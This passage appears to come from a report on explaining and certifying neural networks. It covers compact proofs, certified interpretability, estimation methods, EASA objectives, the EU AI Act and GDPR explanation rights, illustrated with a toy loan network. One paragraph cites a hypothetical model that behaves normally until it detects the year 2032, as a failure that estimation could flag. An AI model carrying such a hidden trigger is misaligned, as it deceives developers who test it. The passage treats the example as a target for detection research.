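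The last column shows how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behavior after accepting the proof's assumptions, so a lower figure means the proof uses more understanding. The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than checking every sequence and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof reduces the operations by only another factor of 16 and loses another 25 points.

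The accuracy bound falls because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was higher for networks whose attention matched the simple pattern more closely. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest that the bound can measure how faithful an explanation is.

Small errors can also add up. The attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices. Simplifying the product caused little error, but when the team simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound became worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in real networks. Their network had only one layer, and the lack of a short explanation would be a serious obstacle for networks with many layers.

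*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) builds on this work and on follow-ups by Wu et al. and by Jaburi et al. It treats compact proofs as a test for any explanation of a network's mechanism. A verifier program receives the weights and the explanation, and the explanation is better if the program proves a tighter bound or runs faster.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses proofs to check whether a finding about one input also holds for nearby inputs. Earlier researchers had found that two attention heads in the first layer of the language model GPT-2 small attend to a repeated name. On 60 test sentences, one head did so in all 60 and the other in 36. The team allowed changes of up to 0.0005 in each number that represents the words. They could certify that the first head's main target stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but they could certify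 this for the second head in only one. These changes are far smaller than replacing a word. Even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement. For deeper layers, the method relies on a sampled estimate of its own error, multiplied by a safety factor, so those results are strong tests but not full proofs.

### Estimates instead of proofs

One way to avoid worst-case errors is to estimate a network's behavior instead of proving a bound. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, looks for ways to calculate average outputs from the weights without running the model.

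Suppose incomes and debts in the loan network follow independent bell curves with means of 30,000 and 20,000 euros and standard deviations of 10,000. Then x1 − x2 follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, and a standard formula gives the average of h1 as 1.20. The average of h2 is 0.40. We can then calculate the average score, 1.20 − 2·0.40 − 1 = −0.60, without scoring any applicants. In a deeper network, the values leaving a ReLU no longer follow a bell curve, so the method has to track corrections from layer to layer.

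The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets random sampling as the standard for an estimator to match, where the estimator may use the network's weights and an explanation of its structure. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success for networks of plain layers with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its best methods were more accurate than sampling for the same number of operations, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations to reach the same accuracy. But they often took longer to run because the team had not optimized the software.

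These methods depend on the weights being random and do not track the structure that training creates. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained models, shows how much harder trained weights are to handle. Doing as well as sampling on one of its models, which has only 432 parameters, would count as a major research breakthrough.

The work targets failures too rare for tests to find. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A test on ordinary inputs would miss this, but the weights must contain whatever produces the change. An estimate of this kind could warn developers about such a failure, but it could not prove that one will never occur.

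### When does a guarantee also explain?

A certificate alone explains very little. If the lender tells Ben that his approval is safe within 2,760 euros, he doesn't learn why he was approved or what would change the decision. As described earlier, Woodward requires a generalization that covers at least one different output, and a certificate covers only inputs that get the same output. A failed proof can be more informative, because a verifier that disproves a claim usually supplies a counterexample, which works as a counterfactual explanation.

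A short enough proof can explain why a guarantee holds. Suppose the lender wants to prove that it never approves anyone whose debt equals or exceeds their income. It could check all 1.25 billion such combinations of whole-euro amounts up to 50,000, or it could observe that h1 is 0 for all of them, so the score is −1 − 2·h2, which is never above −1. Both proofs are valid, but only the second shows why the claim is true. A branch-and-bound proof with millions of cases is more like the exhaustive check.

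Gross and colleagues found some support for this in their transformers. One of their proofs replaces the direct path's varying effect with an average and loses hardly any accuracy, which shows that this path barely depends on the last number. But they concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The proofs mostly confirmed and measured what they already understood.

### What the guarantees leave out

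A proof that a network meets a specification does not show that the specification is the right one. A network that refused everyone would have a perfect robustness certificate for every applicant. Ben's certificate does not show that he can repay the loan or that the debt penalty is fair. It also does not cover the clerk's mistake of typing his debt as 100,000 euros instead of 10,000, which is far outside any certified distance.

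A proof may also cover different changes from those that matter in practice. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerned classifiers for indoor robots. The tools settled nearly all of them, but the proofs covered camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimeter. Another set used a second neural network to produce realistic distortions of handwritten digits, so its proofs cover only the distortions that network can generate.

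The sentence classifiers have both problems. Their designers used a language model to turn each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of numbers, drew the smallest box around them and checked whether the classifier gave every point in the box the same label. Most points in such a box probably do not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may never occur in practice. A paraphrase the designers did not think of may fall outside the box. The proofs also cover only the classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger language model that supplies its inputs.

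## What do safety certifiers ask for at each level?

Certification is a formal finding by an assessor that a system meets stated requirements. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works for conventional machines. The manufacturer identifies situations that could hurt people, assesses how dangerous each one is, and follows a standard for avoiding design errors and limiting random faults. An independent body then checks the evidence against the standard. Assessors need other evidence for machine-learning models, because engineers can't trace a learned weight to a requirement as they can each part of a program whose rules they wrote themselves.

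The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and their equipment, has set out in detail what that evidence might be.

### Two levels and two audiences

EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a study with the avionics company Daedalean, starts from the distinction between explaining a system and explaining an output. Like Erasmus and colleagues, it counts the architecture and parameters as an explanation of both, even when nobody can understand them. It adds that output explanations usually "trade generality for simplicity". According to the study, regulators, designers and accident investigators would use both kinds of explanation, while pilots would use only explanations of outputs.

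In March 2024 EASA built on this study in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper, which is guidance rather than law, sets objectives for companies seeking approval (applicants) and suggests ways to meet many of them. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2), and it divides explainability by audience. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Operational explainability is for people who use the outputs at work, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

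This division does not match the division between system and output, because each audience can need both levels.

| Audience | About the system | About one output |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, authorities, investigators | Does the model rely on anything it should not? | Why did it give this output just before the accident? |
| Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers | How does it usually behave? | Why does it suggest this airport for a diversion? |

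Users mostly learn about the system during their own training, before they see its outputs. EASA calls this "latent explainability", because a pilot who knows how a system works can often interpret its outputs without further help.

### What engineers and investigators need

EASA's first three explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-03, ask applicants to list the people other than users who need explanations, state what each group needs them for, and document methods that meet those needs "at AI/ML item and/or output level". "Item" here means the model, so an item-level explanation is a system-level one. The "and/or" leaves applicants free to provide explanations at either level or both.

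Explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias, and help to show that the model has no unintended behavior. The last goal is much harder than the others because it concerns everything the model might do.

The concept paper refers applicants to *CoDANN II* for methods but calls the examples illustrative. At the system level, the examples are pictures of an image network's filters and generated or real images that strongly activate part of the network. At the output level, they are local approximations such as LIME, pictures of activations, and saliency maps.

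According to *CoDANN II*, noisy filters may reveal that a network needs more training, but clean ones do not show that training succeeded. It adds that generated images can look quite different if a researcher changes the settings, and that papers tend to show the ones that are easiest to interpret. The study also cites Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests and warns that explanations can give people false confidence. These methods can therefore find some unintended behavior but cannot show that there is none.

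The remaining objectives for this audience are more concrete, and most do not require an explanation in the usual sense. They depend on the operational design domain, which describes the conditions the applicant designed the model for, including the range and distribution of its inputs. The table applies these objectives to the loan network, with a domain of incomes and debts from 0 to 50,000 euros.

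| Objective | What the applicant should build in | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output | A warning that few past borrowers resembled this applicant |
| EXP-05 | A check that inputs stay within the domain | An alert for any debt above 50,000 euros |
| EXP-06 | A check that outputs stay within performance limits | An alert if too many approved borrowers default |
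| EXP-07 | A check that confidence stays high enough | A rule that sends doubtful cases to a loan officer |
| EXP-09 | Records that can explain behavior afterward | The income and debt as typed, and the score |

EXP-08 adds the results of these checks to the records. An alert under EXP-05 would have caught the clerk's mistake in typing Ben's debt as 100,000 euros. If the clerk had typed 30,000, the figure would have been within the domain, and only the records would have helped. A check on the distribution of inputs covers cases where every application is within range but the applicants as a group no longer resemble those in the training data, which could happen if the lender began to attract people with large debts.

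The records are for monitoring safety in daily operation, checking whether the model's performance is drifting, and investigating accidents. For accidents, EASA suggests that an airborne system store its data in crashworthy memory, with enough detail to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs.

### Learning assurance

These objectives supplement learning assurance, EASA's main source of confidence in a model. In learning assurance, an applicant follows planned steps to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works well enough on new data. The applicant documents where the data came from, whether they represent the intended conditions, how training went and how the finished model performed.

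*CoDANN II* describes correct data and learning assurance together as "a mathematical proof of the correctness of the system", and therefore as a system-level explanation. That seems too strong, because the guarantees behind it concern average performance on data from the same source as the training data. They do not show that every output is correct or which features of the input the network responds to. By 2024, EASA had acknowledged that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex model transparent enough. It still treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, since explaining a model is of little use if nobody has shown that it works.

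An explanation also has to describe the model installed on the aircraft. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then shrink it to fit the aircraft's hardware, for example by rounding its weights or removing parts that contribute little. *CoDANN II* distinguishes several standards for comparing the two versions. For every input, their outputs could be identical or differ by only a small amount, or the outputs could agree only on average.

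The loan network shows why the choice matters. If an engineer removed h2 to save memory, the network would follow the "debt + 1" rule, which matches 94.7% of the original decisions when applicants are spread evenly over the domain. The smaller network would therefore pass a test that requires 94% average agreement. But it would no longer apply the penalty for debts above 20,000 euros, so any explanation that mentioned the penalty would be false.

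### What users need

EASA sets ten objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, for operational explainability. Applicants first decide which outputs need an explanation. The objectives then cover five attributes.

| Attribute | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| Understandability | Present the explanation clearly and without ambiguity |
| Relevance | Let the user judge whether the decision or action is appropriate |
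| Level of abstraction | Fit the detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust |
| Timeliness | Decide when the explanation appears, and provide more on request |
| Validity | Make sure that the explanation is valid |

A relevant explanation might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed or the source of its data. Two pilots may have weather information from different sources, and both need to know which one the system used. When the system should explain an action depends on the action. If it can lower the landing gear, it should inform the crew beforehand, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may be useful only afterward.

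EASA also recognizes the conflict between generality and simplicity discussed earlier. A detailed explanation may help a pilot understand more but takes effort to process, while a very short one may leave the pilot confused. The concept paper gives no formula for the right balance, but it suggests that designers could set the level of detail, let users choose it, or have the system adapt it to the situation.

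Users' need for explanations grows with the system's role until the flight is fully autonomous. An improved display of nearby aircraft (Level 1A) needs only to meet existing rules for cockpit design. An assistant that proposes a diversion airport (Level 1B) needs to provide explanations, as do systems that share tasks with a pilot. A fully autonomous flight (Level 3B) has no user to receive an operational explanation, but engineers and investigators would still need their own explanations.

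The scheme is weakest on validity. EASA describes how an applicant might comply with each of the other four attributes, but for validity it states the objective in one sentence and suggests no method. Applicants probably need guidance most on this attribute, because explanation methods often disagree about the same output.

### From the concept paper to proposed rules

EASA had already started to set requirements for individual projects. In April 2022, its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* set a special condition, which is a requirement for new technology that existing specifications do not cover. EASA noted in it that the specifications for small airplanes did not adequately address explainability.

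On November 10, 2025, EASA published a more general proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA's summary, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the specifications as not tied to any particular technology. The main change was therefore that objectives applicants could use voluntarily became draft regulatory text.

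120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-regulation site, summarizes EASA's proposed provisions. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and include operational explainability as part of human-centered design. Applicants would classify each hazard by its severity and likelihood, and that classification would determine how much assurance a system needs. The proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI verification tools whose results no person checks independently.

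The consultation ended on February 10, 2026. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, and 120magl says it would adapt the general framework to particular areas, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. At the end of May, the only 2026 proposal listed in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* concerned aerodromes. A paper EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and mentioned no second one.

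On June 3, 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds advanced automation (Level 3), reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. Comments closed on August 12, and in early December EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still called the document "Proposed Issue 3". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on the draft, reports that it still separates operational from development explainability. The draft also treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least establish that it occurred under conditions the applicant had declared and tested.

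Applicants still have to work out much of the practice themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods to use for concepts such as the operational design domain.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, covers many sectors. It affects aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules take the Act's requirements into account. The Act applies directly to systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk. If the loan network were real, its provider (the company that developed it or had it developed) would have to meet the Act's requirements. A bank that used it would be a deployer.

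Three parts of the Act bear on the two levels of explanation.

| Provision | What it requires | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, technical documentation | The system's general logic, architecture, main design choices, training data and test results | System |
| Article 13, information for deployers | Enough transparency for deployers to interpret outputs and use them appropriately | Mostly output |
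| Annex VII, assessment by an outside body | Access to the data and, under strict conditions, to the trained model and its parameters | System |

Under Annex IV, the provider has to describe how the system works but does not have to hand over its weights. The file for the loan network could state that debt lowers the score and that large debts lower it faster. To confirm the threshold of 20,000 euros, an assessor would also need to see the parameters or query the network.

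Annex VII makes access to the parameters a last resort. The assessor must need it to judge whether the system complies, must have exhausted all other reasonable means, and must give reasons for the request. Casper and colleagues argue instead that rigorous audits need such access from the start. Credit scoring does not require an outside assessor, because the Act lets providers assess their own systems. Outside bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems and products that already need independent approval, such as many medical devices.

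Article 13 is less precise about explanations than EASA's concept paper. The instructions for a high-risk system must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The Act does not name a method, a level of detail or a test for whether an explanation is correct. A technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025) sets out explainability objectives for different groups, including auditors and regulators, and may supply some of the missing detail.

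Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements were to start on August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed amending the Act to postpone them until no later than December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. Providers can confirm the current dates in the latest consolidated text, since those in the 2024 text may have changed.

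### A pass/fail test for road vehicles

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, gives explanations a more specific purpose. Fresz and colleagues report that it recommends analyzing whether machine-learning software bases its decisions on relevant data or on artifacts, meaning accidental features of the data. Developers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion when they validate or test a model.

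EASA asks who needs an explanation and what for, while this criterion concerns one particular fault. The husky classifier that relied on snow would fail such a test if the test images included examples that revealed this reliance. A pass would be harder to interpret, because a pedestrian detector might attend to pedestrians in every test image and still rely on pavement markings in situations nobody tested. The analysis also needs an explanation method that reflects what the network has learned.

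### What 15 experts expected

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 people who knew about both AI certification and explainable AI. They asked what the participants had used explanations for and whether explanations should be part of certification.

Several participants had found explanations useful in development. One had found errors in an image application, another had discovered bias in a text application, and a third had found new groups in the data that specialists considered sensible. Others said that methods missed frequency patterns in time series and that some explanations were too complicated for their users. One participant said that counterfactuals failed because too many features were sensitive or impossible to change.

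Most participants considered explanations helpful for certification but not sufficient. Eight expected them to have a medium impact, three low, three low to medium, and one medium to high. Those who favored using them saw them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing, formal verification and human inspection. Almost all doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without user studies, which is a problem for a law that requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent".

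None of the six participants with the most certification experience expected more than a medium impact. The two with the least answered "medium" and "medium to high". In such a small group, this difference could easily be chance. The researchers also recruited people from their own networks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Participants commonly used feature attributions, especially SHAP, so the study is more informative about output-level explanations than about tracing a network's mechanism, which several named as a hope for the future.

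Two participants with extensive certification experience said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. Certifiers assume that documents describe the real product. An explanation may fail to do so even if the manufacturer is honest, because the method that produced it may be unreliable. A dishonest manufacturer could also produce a misleading explanation on purpose. Fresz and colleagues cite research showing that people can construct almost any explanation they like, even with established methods.

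This could take little effort in the loan network, because the Shapley value of Ana's income depends on the baseline. A lender that wanted to show that income played no part in her refusal could choose Ben as the baseline, and every number in its file would still be correct. To detect this, an assessor would have to ask for the baseline, know why it matters and recompute the result with other baselines.

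Someone also has to take responsibility for such errors. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, but the researchers think this is hardly possible with current methods. Alternatively, certifiers could examine how manufacturers produce the explanations, though many lack the expertise.

### Could reliability replace explanation?

Some researchers think certification should not depend on explanations at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London compares AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium treats bipolar disorder, but they had evidence that both drugs helped patients. London argues that medical AI should likewise have to be shown to be accurate in careful studies, and that a plausible explanation is a poor substitute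 for this evidence.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a related view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They argue that people can justifiably trust an algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable, and that four things can show its reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They also argue that explaining an algorithm with a second algorithm only raises the question of why anyone should trust the second one. Some interviewees made the same point about SHAP and LIME. But Durán and Jongsma do not think reliability alone justifies acting on a result, since a doctor also has to consider what is good for the patient.

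Fresz and colleagues describe Landgrebe's alternative, "certified AI". Developers would specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and test it, using formal logic in parts of the design. This is closest to conventional certification. It requires that someone can write the specification, which is easier for a rule about debt than for recognizing a pedestrian.

The way we license people partly supports all three positions. Examiners can't read a pilot's brain, so they rely on training, tests and flight hours. *CoDANN II* argues that learning assurance explains a network better than anyone can explain complex human decisions. But it also notes that we have about 200,000 years of experience with how people handle situations outside their training. We have far less experience with how neural networks fail.

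Testing alone also cannot establish that a failure is extremely rare. Suppose regulators allow a failure no more than once in a billion hours, which is what "extremely improbable" means in 120magl's account of the EASA proposal. If failures occur at random, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours (about 342,000 years) without a failure to give 95% confidence that the system meets that limit. For a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, 300,000 hours without a failure would be enough, and 100 systems running continuously would reach that in about four months. A trial like London's can therefore support a claim that failures are moderately rare, but evidence from the design is also needed to show that they are extremely rare.

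A system-level explanation could provide some of that evidence by showing which tests are informative. One interviewee pointed out that testers of ordinary software assume that one input can stand for a group of similar ones and that a competent programmer does not make completely unpredictable errors. Neither assumption is safe for a trained network. A tester who knew nothing about the loan network might treat all debts as one group and check mostly small ones, while a tester who knew its four regions would test each of them. Since the score is linear within a region, three well-chosen applicants per region, or twelve in all, would be enough to check the whole function. Large networks have too many regions for this, but even a partial account of a mechanism can suggest where to look. For example, the OpenAI team predicted from a circuit that its model would fail on very long lists.

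Buijsman and Herman Veluwenkamp raise a different objection in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (2022). A user who cannot independently check an output depends completely on the system, and its overall reliability does not help when that particular output is wrong. They argue that designers should give users "defeaters", which are either signs that the system is unreliable in the case at hand or independent evidence that its output is wrong. Their case study is an algorithm the Dutch tax agency used to classify people by risk.

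This is a strong argument that an average error rate is not enough, but it does not show that users need explanations. EASA's alerts for unusual inputs and low confidence also give users a reason to doubt an output, without explaining why the model produced it. In the apartment-price experiments, pointing out the unusual apartments almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights. An alert may therefore help a busy pilot more than a detailed explanation would. Applicants should test this with users before claiming that operational explanations improve safety.

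One interviewee suggested a more fundamental change, permitting AI in traffic if it is likely to reduce deaths and injuries overall. The draft of EASA's Issue 03 moves slightly in this direction. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system that demonstrably improves safety could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, but never for the most catastrophic failures. The remaining requirements would still apply.

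Every system seems to need reliability evidence, which may be enough for a low-risk system with good monitoring. The case for system-level explanations is strongest when failures are too rare to test for or conditions may change. Output-level explanations are most justified in investigations, where people have time to study them and already know that something went wrong.

### Claims in a certification file

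An applicant's file contains many separate claims, and an explanation that supports one may be irrelevant to another. For the loan network, the claims might include the following.

| Claim | Can the system level support it? | Can the output level support it? |
|---|---|---|
| More debt never raises the score | Yes, the parameters prove it | Only by failing to find a counterexample |
| The model never uses the applicant's postcode | Yes, because it has no such input | No, a sample can only limit how often this happens |
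| Fewer than 5% of approved borrowers default | No, this needs data on real borrowers | No |
| Loan officers notice wrong decisions | Partly, through their training | Partly, if a study of users confirms it |
| Investigators can find out why the lender refused Ben | Partly, if they have the exact version of the model | Yes, together with the recorded inputs |
| The installed model is the one that the assessor examined | Yes, by comparing the two sets of parameters | No, because different models can agree on the sampled cases |

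The postcode claim is easy to check here only because the network has two inputs. In an image classifier, the same information might enter through thousands of pixels, and the assessor might have to rely on a sample of explained outputs. If she examined 300 randomly chosen decisions, all correctly explained, and found no use of the forbidden feature, she could be 95% confident that the model uses it in fewer than 1% of cases. If 100,000 people apply each year, the model could still be using it for almost 1,000 of them.

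## What must a person be told about a decision made on them?

Certification mostly concerns the lender and its assessor, but Ana has legal rights too. For several years, lawyers disagreed about whether EU law entitled her to an explanation of her refusal or only to a description of the scoring system.

### The dispute over EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions, such as refusing a loan, that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Articles 13 to 15 entitle that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Some early commentators concluded that the GDPR had created a right to explanation.

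In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) separated explanations of "system functionality", such as the types of data a credit-scoring system considers, from explanations of "specific decisions", such as how the system weighted one applicant's data. This is close to the division between the system level and the output level. They also separated explanations given before a decision from those given afterward, and argued that before a decision a company can explain only the system.

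Wachter and colleagues looked in three places in the GDPR for a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Article 22 lists safeguards for automated decisions, including human review and a way to contest the result, but not an explanation. Only Recital 71 mentions one, and recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. The omission from Article 22 looked deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed putting the right there. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company collects data, which is usually before it has decided anything, so the company can usually explain only the system. Article 15 lets people request information later, but Wachter and colleagues thought it too covered only the system. They concluded that the GDPR gave people a limited "right to be informed".

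Their argument about timing is weaker for simple models, as they partly acknowledge. If the lender had published its loan rule, Ana could have worked out before applying that it would refuse her.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, agreed that no single provision creates the right but denied that it is "illusory". They argued that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also doubted that explanations of a whole system can be neatly separated from explanations of its individual outputs, since someone who knows how a system works and what data it used can often see why it gave a particular result. This is a legal version of the entailment argument, and it is also weak when the system is too complex to follow.

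Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made a slightly different distinction in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). A model-centric explanation covers the model as a whole, including its training and performance. A subject-centric explanation starts from one person's data and covers the model's behavior around it, as LIME does. They thought subject-centric explanations were more promising for individuals, but doubted that many people would have the time or expertise to use them. They put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, including impact assessments and certification.

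### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that, contrary to the assessment, suggested very good credit.

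An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company had not told CK enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment declined to act. CK sued again. A court-appointed expert advised that she needed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. For Ana, the equivalent would be her income and debt, the network's formula, her value of 0.5 for each hidden unit, and the fact that every debt up to 20,000 euros gives h2 a value of 0. The expert also wanted CK to see a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so she could check the company's account.

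The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this was required by EU law. The CJEU began with the word "meaningful". The Dutch version suggests useful information, the Romanian relevant and the Polish important, and the CJEU treated these meanings as complementary. It then turned to the purpose of the information, reasoning that people cannot properly exercise their right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. It therefore held that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

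So the CJEU rejected Wachter and colleagues' reading of Article 15, though it used much the same distinction. It also used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had already proposed that explanations cover both the system and the specific result, as the Dutch research program AlgoSoc (2024) had noted.

To meet this duty, a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", however complex its system, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Merely handing over a complex formula or describing every step is not concise and intelligible enough. On this point the law is closer to Räz than to Erasmus and colleagues, who accept a list of weights. But a formula fails because it is complex, not because it is mathematical, so the two-clause loan rule might well pass if the lender put it into words.

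The CJEU added that, in cases like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, had proposed such counterfactual explanations as a way around the legal and technical barriers to explaining a model's internal logic.

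The word "actually" may matter most. Income and debt tied in average Shapley values in the earlier example, so a lender could tell Ana that the two count equally, although debt counts three times as much for her. A simplified rule could also mislead her. The "debt + 1" rule implies that an income of 35,000 euros would have been enough, but the network would score her −1 at that income and refuse her again.

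The judgment is less clear about how anyone can check an explanation. The Advocate General had wanted people to be able to verify objectively that the stated method led to the result, but the CJEU did not repeat that test. AlgoSoc pointed out that such verification is hard to combine with a short, plain explanation, and suggested that requiring it might push companies toward simpler models. The CJEU confirmed that people have a separate right to check the personal data itself.

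### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would expose a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

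This procedure also partly solves the problem of checking, because an authority with the parameters can run the network on Ana's figures.

Two later developments affect how people use the right. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling. In March 2026 the CJEU held that a company may refuse an access request made solely to obtain compensation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*.

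### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains its own right to explanation, set out in *Article 86* (on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). The right applies when a deployer, such as a bank, bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

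Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Radtke argues in *Right to explanation* that the GDPR now provides most of what Article 86 does, so Article 86 mainly adds an explanation of the system's role in the procedure. Unlike Article 86, though, the GDPR right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer genuinely reconsidered Ana's case and then refused her partly because of the score, Article 86 could be more useful to her.

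The consumer federation BEUC (2026) wants these explanations to cover the system's purpose, the specific data used and how the system reached the result. It says they should let people recognize a violation of their rights, which is a higher standard than letting them understand the outcome.

The date from which Article 86 applies is open to dispute. The AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), it kept August 2, 2026 as the Act's general starting date but postponed the requirements for listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed part, so it appears to apply already, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in that part. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027, while Ana could reply that credit scoring is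 already on the list. A recital of the amending law on EUR-Lex also describes a grace period for systems already on the market if their design stays unchanged, and it is unclear whether this limits Article 86 as well.

### Specific reasons under US law

The US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

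This is a modest duty that applies to individual outputs. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. Ana's notice could read "excessive obligations in relation to income", one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form. That reason would be true, but she would not learn about the threshold or how much debt she would have to repay.

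The commentary also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. One accepted method picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. Both are feature attributions, but with different baselines, so two lenders could follow the rules and give different reasons for the same refusal. Debt is Ana's top reason with either baseline used earlier, but in closer cases the top reason could depend on the baseline.

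In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a circular that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to understand. The agency can withdraw a circular, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the data processing, which may be a credit agency | The deployer, such as a bank | The lender |
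| Which decisions | Solely automated, with significant effects | Based on a listed high-risk system, with significant effects | Refusals of credit, automated or not |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The specific principal reasons |
| Main level | Both | Both | Output |

### A notice for Ana

The following notice would plausibly meet the CJEU's test.

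> We refused your loan application because your debt is too high for your income. A computer program made this decision using your income (30,000 euros), your debt (25,000 euros), and no other information about you. For debts above 20,000 euros, we require an income of 30,000 euros plus 3,000 euros for every 1,000 euros of debt above 20,000, so you would have needed an income of 45,000 euros. With your current income, we would have approved you if you owed 20,000 euros or less. You can tell us if either figure is wrong, ask a member of staff to review the decision, give us your point of view, or challenge the result.

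| Part of the notice | Where the lender gets it | Level |
|---|---|---|
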